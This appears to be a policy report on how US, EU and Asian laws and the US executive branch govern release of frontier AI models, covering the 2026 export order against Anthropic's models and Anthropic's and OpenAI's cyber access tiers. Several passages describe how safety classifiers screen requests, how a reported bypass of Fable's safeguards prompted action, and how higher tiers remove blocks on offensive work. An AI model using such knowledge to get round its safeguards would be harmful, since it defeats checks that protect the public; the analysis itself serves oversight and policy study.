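The amendments replaced New York's original definition of a large developer, which was based on computing costs, with California's $500 million revenue test. This is closer to the rule Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted, which depends more on the company than on any single model. But a start-up could build a dangerous model before its revenue reaches $500 million, and it would escape the heaviest duties in both states.

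New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general can seek these penalties. The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules and has its own enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

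The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which was the most important change for misuse.

| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish or report | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 bans on sexual images (from 2 December 2026) | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | Nothing specific | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher |
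| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 (duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | A public summary of training data; documents and serious incident reports for regulators | The Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (from 1 January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
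| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same group as SB 53 | Safety framework, disclosures, incident reports | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### China and South Korea

China requires some identity checks. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, and must not let unverified users publish through the service. Under separate rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers that find a user breaking the law must take action, such as restricting or closing the account, and report the user's conduct to the authorities.

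These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, and they are also tools of political censorship. They make users easier to trace but don't require providers to check whether a user has a legitimate reason to use a dangerous capability.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU model. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks, but its maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

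### Whether any of these laws would have kept Mythos Preview restricted

Suppose Anthropic had decided in April 2026 to sell Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card, despite the model's ability to find software flaws.

SB 53 itself would not have stopped the sale. Anthropic would have had to publish a transparency report and follow its own framework. If the framework ruled out such a release, going ahead would have violated the law. But the company could first have changed the framework and published the new version with its reasons for the change, as long as it made no misleading claims about the danger. The RAISE Act, which was not yet in force, works in much the same way.

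EU law would have been a more serious obstacle, because it would have required Anthropic to mitigate the systemic risks of the model's use in Europe. Vetting customers is one way to do that. Training the model to refuse attack requests and adding classifiers might also have met the requirement, but the Commission could have argued that these measures were inadequate. In April the Commission could not yet have imposed a fine or ordered a withdrawal. If a company tried the same thing now, the Commission could restrict the model, though probably only after customers had begun using it.

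If a company's published framework promises an access tier that reserves a certain capability for vetted users, SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce that promise, which would otherwise be ordinary company policy. The company still chooses whether to make the promise and how strict to make it.

### What the maximum penalties amount to

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals just under eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes.

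The EU's maximum of 3% equals about 11 days of turnover in the year before the fine. For a company growing this fast, the maximum depends heavily on which year that is. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter that year had matched it, annual turnover would have been $5.6 billion, and a fine in 2026 could have reached $168 million, or about 22 hours of revenue at the later rate. A fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, those two quarters alone would put the maximum above $1 billion.

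An attorney general could allege several violations at once, so the total penalty could exceed $1 million. A penalty can also damage a company's reputation. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is more than 17 hours of sales, which makes it harder to ignore.

Still, the state penalties seem better suited to deterring late paperwork than to influencing a decision about whether to release a model. If holding back a model cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, it would lose more than $1 million in about 13 hours. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but even $10 million would have been about 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

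### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it.

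The executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it by statute, or a court would have to strike it down. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The threat of a lawsuit didn't stop New York, which completed its amendments three months after the order.

If the federal government overrode both laws without replacing them, no general U.S. law would require American developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Those that sell models in Europe would still have to meet the EU's requirements.

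### Whether transparency is enough

One argument for transparency duties is that outsiders can see little of a company's testing and safety practices. Incident reports and whistleblower protections can help regulators learn some of this. Benifei's complaint about the blog post suggests that even the EU, which has the strictest of the three laws, doesn't yet get this information reliably.

Requiring companies to publish their own frameworks is also more flexible than listing safeguards in law. A company can update its framework within weeks, whereas legislators would struggle to write a list that would still suit the next generation of models. Publishing documents also costs much less than a licensing system would, and SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its most demanding duties.

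Critics can reply that disclosure alone doesn't keep a dangerous capability from anyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047, the stronger California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required annual audits by independent assessors and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 dropped both provisions. Without required audits, the attorney general may learn that a company has ignored its framework only from insiders or after a visible failure.

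The critics are right about the two state laws, which govern what a developer discloses and whether it follows its own commitments but set no minimum level of safety. The critics are only partly right about the EU, whose duty to mitigate risks sets a standard, though a vague one. Its strictness will depend on what the Commission accepts as adequate, and the Commission's replies to OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real evidence of that.

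## How the US government restricts the release of the strongest models

The AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but no US statute expressly gives a federal agency that power. In June 2026 the Trump administration tried to control releases in two other ways. The President signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the strongest models, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two models that Anthropic had already launched.

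### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design the review. The text in the Federal Register sets out four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, which tests a model's cyber abilities, and choose the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
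2. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model passes the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

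The section ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long early access may last, or require the developer ever to release the model to everyone else. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

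Section 3 gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something alarming during the 30 days. They can ask the developer to wait or add safeguards, but the developer can refuse.

The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model under the order's wording.

These terms are weak because of a dispute over an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days of access. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve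 days later, Trump signed the version with 30 days of access and the disclaimer.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had been evaluating models since 2024, well before the order, under public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, when CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments. Under the order, the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered". Tillipman accepts that the tests should stay secret, because developers could otherwise tune their models to them. She objects to also hiding the standard, especially since the order gives developers no way to challenge a designation.

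### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. The framework under the executive order was not due until almost two months after the launch, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government among those that helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before it.

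At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get an export licence for named items, and it takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Under this letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world.

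In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered, for example, a Spanish student on a visa in Boston. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. It had good reason to be cautious, because a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Applying for licences would not have solved the problem quickly either, because by its own account Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

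The letter followed a report that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

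Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. In a new letter, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again.

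Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version Anthropic had built to be safe enough for the public, possibly because Commerce could approve a list of named organisations but nobody could approve Fable's users one by one. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Commerce had allowed both models to return to their respective users. By then, the public had been without Fable for almost three weeks.

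It is less clear what Anthropic had to do in return. Forlini (2026) writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with the company to strengthen security before the models came back. Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" is too vague for another developer to measure itself against, so it gives little guidance on how to end a similar order.

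### The powers that Commerce cited

Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after Anthropic received it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

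The emerging-technology power helps Commerce in one respect, because it expressly lists informing a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. Commerce would have to show either that an earlier process had already identified models like Fable 5 or that it may impose the control first and identify the technology later.

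The Act also defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any item for which Anthropic's models were necessary.

The military-intelligence rule suits the danger better than it suits the scope of the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule concerns particular countries and users, while the letter covered every foreign person, including, for example, a Canadian accountant with no link to any military. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the choice of this rule odd and adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

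Commerce has sent is-informed letters for years, mostly to stop American companies from selling semiconductors or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the tool is therefore not new, but the breadth of this letter is unprecedented.

Commerce could instead have written a public rule for all developers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could still use its temporary category for newly controlled items, once it has identified which technical features make a model worrying. Such a rule would at least tell companies in advance what concerns the government.

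### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an American company gives controlled technical drawings to a French engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the main legal dispute is whether Anthropic releases either when a foreign customer types a question into Fable 5.

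Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Commerce's authority was plausible but depended on what it was controlling. Model weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to fix the reported weakness.

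The letter went much further and treated access to the running model as needing a licence. Harvard Law Review argues that this reads the word "release" too broadly. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce's past advice also supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the department's website when the firm wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to items already covered by export law. The vote suggests many lawmakers thought Commerce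 lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power an agency already claims.

One possible defence of the letter relies on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a Chinese laboratory can copy some of Fable's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions, giving the laboratory access might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving someone that version as a deemed export. The comparison with ordinary software is good but imperfect, because distillation can be done on a much larger scale.

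Rozenshtein offers a theory that avoids the problem of access. The regulations cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and information needed to develop or use these items can also count as controlled technology. If Fable wrote such information for a customer abroad, the answer itself could be the export, and Anthropic would clearly have released it by sending it.

Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models but not particular answers or the controlled items they might help with. Answers nobody has requested yet are also only potential information. Rozenshtein himself acknowledges that the theory doesn't automatically support a ban on all foreign use. Most questions to Fable have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

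The critics have the stronger case on access, mainly because the department's published opinions support them. Rozenshtein's theory is more promising for the government, but it would justify an order to block certain answers better than it justifies the order Lutnick signed.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department had acted on its "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The letter had not gone through an interagency review, and Kessler said it didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have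 to approve an is-informed letter.

That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it is less convincing for the emerging-technology power, which depends on an interagency process to identify the technology. The answers that S&P Global reported also dealt with procedure and risk, and did not explain why remote use should count as an export.

A court may never decide whether Commerce had the authority to impose the controls. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did not. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which makes such suits harder to win. Commerce also lifted the controls soon after the suit was filed, so a judge could decide that there is nothing left to rule on.

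### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. Instead, at the administration's request, it opened a preview for about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, notes that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also said "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default.

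It is unclear how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If Altman's description is accurate, officials were deciding which businesses could buy a commercial product, with no published criteria.

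The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI ended the preview and released the model publicly the next day, so the government's request delayed the public release by 13 days.

Officials did not yet have a finished framework to apply and issued no formal order. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead on 26 June. But Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a developer that released a model over the administration's objections.

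Google also cooperated. On 21 July it said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini.

### The secret framework

The White House said it met the 1 August deadline for completing the framework required by section 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

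The administration did not publish the framework. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read the rules. A White House official told Axios that the rules being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Depending on how officials read these terms, the review could extend beyond cyberattacks to dangers such as biological weapons.

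Companies should submit a model for review when it is close to launch, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework would also limit employees' access, which Nolan takes to mean access by the developer's own staff. This would be an important protection because companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them.

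The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. It therefore doesn't cover some of the models that worry Washington most, including the Chinese models Kimi K3, from Moonshot, and Qwen, from Alibaba. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

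It was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The rule for choosing these partners is perhaps the most important one in a system meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people, and outsiders can't examine it.

Publishing the benchmark could help attackers, and it could help developers pass it without making their models safer. But the rules on eligibility, confidentiality and the selection of partners could be published without revealing any test questions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the secrecy in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September.

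The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models it covered and who could read it. Little is public about its use since August. The executive order doesn't require companies or agencies to disclose which models have been reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked for changes or whether any developer has refused. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, people expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way. If so, the handling of GPT-5.6 is probably the best available guide to how it works.

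### Whether this is licensing

The administration argues that the system is voluntary. The executive order creates no penalty for a developer that stays out, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Two of the companies most affected welcomed it. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It points out that Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it plainly didn't want. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

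The disclaimer does less to answer them than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and Commerce's power over exports comes from a separate law. The government can therefore run a voluntary review and still threaten a developer that ignores it, without contradicting the order's wording. The two tools differ in most other respects:

| | Voluntary framework | Is-informed letter to Anthropic |
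|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order that invokes no specific AI statute | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
| Who decides | NSA director designates models; the developer chooses whether to take part | Commerce Secretary |
| When it applies | Before release | Immediately, even after release |
| How long it lasts | Up to 30 days of government access; no limit on the trusted-partner stage | Until Commerce lifts it |
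| Cost of refusing | No penalty under the order | Civil and criminal penalties |

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence that officials see the tools as connected. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. His reply seems to describe a way of enforcing the order.

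Government contracts could also push companies to take part in the review. Tillipman explains that an agency buying AI services could give extra credit to companies that participate, and later make participation a condition of bidding. The main contractor could then require the same of the developer whose model it uses, even if that developer has no federal contract of its own. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance for agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and was later written into law by Congress.

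Developers also have reason to fear informal punishment. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and the government ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. This history makes it hard to tell whether Commerce acted against Fable 5 only because of the security risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and the worst version of licensing.

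The critics' description is mostly right for the largest American developers of closed models. A company that ignored a request to delay a launch would risk losing both the product and its federal business. But the public evidence is mainly one compulsory order and one delay, both from the summer of 2026. The pressure on small start-ups and developers of open-weight models is also much weaker.

The system also lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing useful. A drug company can read what evidence a regulator expects and can challenge its formal decision. Under the secret framework, a developer may not know the threshold, and the public can't see whether officials let a risky model through. Just Security warns that this favors large companies with good access to the White House, because they can help shape rules that smaller competitors don't know.

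The government may still have been right to restrict the models. The June letter worked within hours, far faster than any prosecution or fine, and a government that found a truly dangerous model on sale would want that speed. Even Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The main problem is that Commerce used a tool designed for shipments to particular buyers. It could require a licence only for foreign users, so it ended up cutting off American users too.

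### Bills in Congress

Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government's role a clearer basis in law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored it, told Nolan that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". In August the Center for American Progress described both bills as recently introduced, early attempts to deal with such problems. The center wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

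A bill that has only been introduced has no legal force, and the prospects for new AI rules looked poor after Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two safety bills in September. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House but was still pending at the end of June, and it covers only foreign access. If it became law, Commerce would have a much stronger basis for another letter like the one it sent to Anthropic, but the Act sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before the department sends one.

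## What each access tier allows

Anthropic and OpenAI usually decide for themselves who may use their models' strongest hacking and biology abilities, though the export order of June 2026 was an exception. Under their own policies, both companies sell models with full safeguards to the public and relax some of those safeguards for approved customers. Of the cyber tiers, only Anthropic's most permissive one has a published role for the US government in reviewing applicants.

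### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers. They cost the same at launch, so a customer could not get Mythos simply by paying more. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage check. The first stage screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse. A separate classifier then examines anything flagged and makes the final decision.

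When the classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this a much better experience than a refusal. Attackers also get less help from Opus 4.8 because it couldn't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Anthropic said the fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at the June launch. In the rest, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But that figure includes everyone who used Fable to write reports or build websites, and a security tester or biologist could have run into the fallback many times a day.

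### How classifiers separate the tiers

After Fable 5 came back online in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers sort requests:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, which helps attackers far more than defenders;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw);
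- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Anthropic designed the public model's classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests and to let benign ones through. The classifiers also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

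Access tiers are for high-risk dual-use work, because the same request could come from a bank's security tester or from a thief. Anthropic wrote that it would block such work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors." After approving a customer, Anthropic can apply a different set of blocks to that customer's account without changing the model.

Anthropic has also changed what it allows the public to do. In September 2026, it began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities. Five months earlier, it had kept Mythos Preview from the public partly because of that model's skill at this work. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the safeguards still sent penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to Opus models. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions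 per session from the cyber safeguards.

### From a pilot to published tiers

OpenAI was first, starting a pilot on 5 February 2026 for users of its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes access based on identity and trust, with a separate invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Anthropic, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview in April, added real-time cyber classifiers to a public model, Opus 4.7, and gave blocked users a link to its new Cyber Verification Program. At first that programme had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable models. The process for getting Mythos was less orderly, and Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. In August OpenAI divided its programme into two tiers under the name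 Daybreak. On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, created three tiers, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

All three tiers include the same models: Mythos 5.1 and later, and Opus and Sonnet 5.5 and later. The tiers differ in which requests the classifiers let through. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) contains the rules.

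Defense Access is for people who protect systems. It covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws. There is no default limit on the number of users.

Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with permission. They may carry out penetration tests, imitate known attackers, and develop exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users.

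Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems (such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that move money between banks) and research into the most severe techniques. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. Even a company that runs a power grid has to show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain which activities it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government, but doesn't explain what officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant.

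Every administrator of an organisation's account counts towards its user limit. If an organisation using Anthropic's API exceeds its limit, it loses the relaxed safeguards everywhere until it is back under the limit. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. A small group is easier to monitor and leaves fewer accounts for an outsider to steal.

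In every tier, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last ban works only against people who state their intent. A thief posing as a penetration tester has no reason to reveal theirs, so above the lowest tier the programme depends heavily on Anthropic admitting the right people.

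The list is not exhaustive, but it is shorter than the list of prohibited uses Anthropic published in the summer, which also included developing malware and hiding from security software. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* shows that under the single-level programme, approval through the ordinary application never unlocked prohibited uses. Red Team Access now covers developing offensive tools, so some work that Anthropic used to block for nearly everyone now appears to be available to approved teams.

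Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated hacking operations with several stages, and Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards on the public model blocked the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. For this kind of task, Defense Access is therefore almost as restrictive as the public product, and Red Team Access removes the restriction. Anthropic designed the tiers it was testing, and 50 attempts is a small sample, but the gap between 46 blocks and none is too large to be chance.

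### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's tiers differ in both their models and their safeguards. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, and it relaxes the safeguards on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. It relaxes the safeguards on more models and adds models that OpenAI has trained for cybersecurity.

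This division follows from the two layers of OpenAI's safeguards. The company uses systems outside the model to check requests, and it trains the model to refuse some of them. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Blue removed the outer checks on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, but the model would still refuse some tasks, such as attacking a live system. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it reserves for Red, to refuse less often.

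OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test measured willingness to respond, so it doesn't show how many answers would have worked in a real attack. It is also a poor measure of Blue's value for defence, because few defenders need help getting around a login. Still, the results are consistent with Anthropic's finding that the first tier adds very little attacking ability and the second adds most of it.

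OpenAI's help page for Daybreak sets out what each tier changes for each model:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
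| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue therefore has no effect on OpenAI's newest models. A researcher with only Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra like any other customer, but has to use GPT-6 Sol or an older model to get fewer refusals. OpenAI may want to watch how people use a new model before it relaxes the safeguards for a large group. If it keeps to this pattern, Blue users will usually do their sensitive work on a slightly outdated model.

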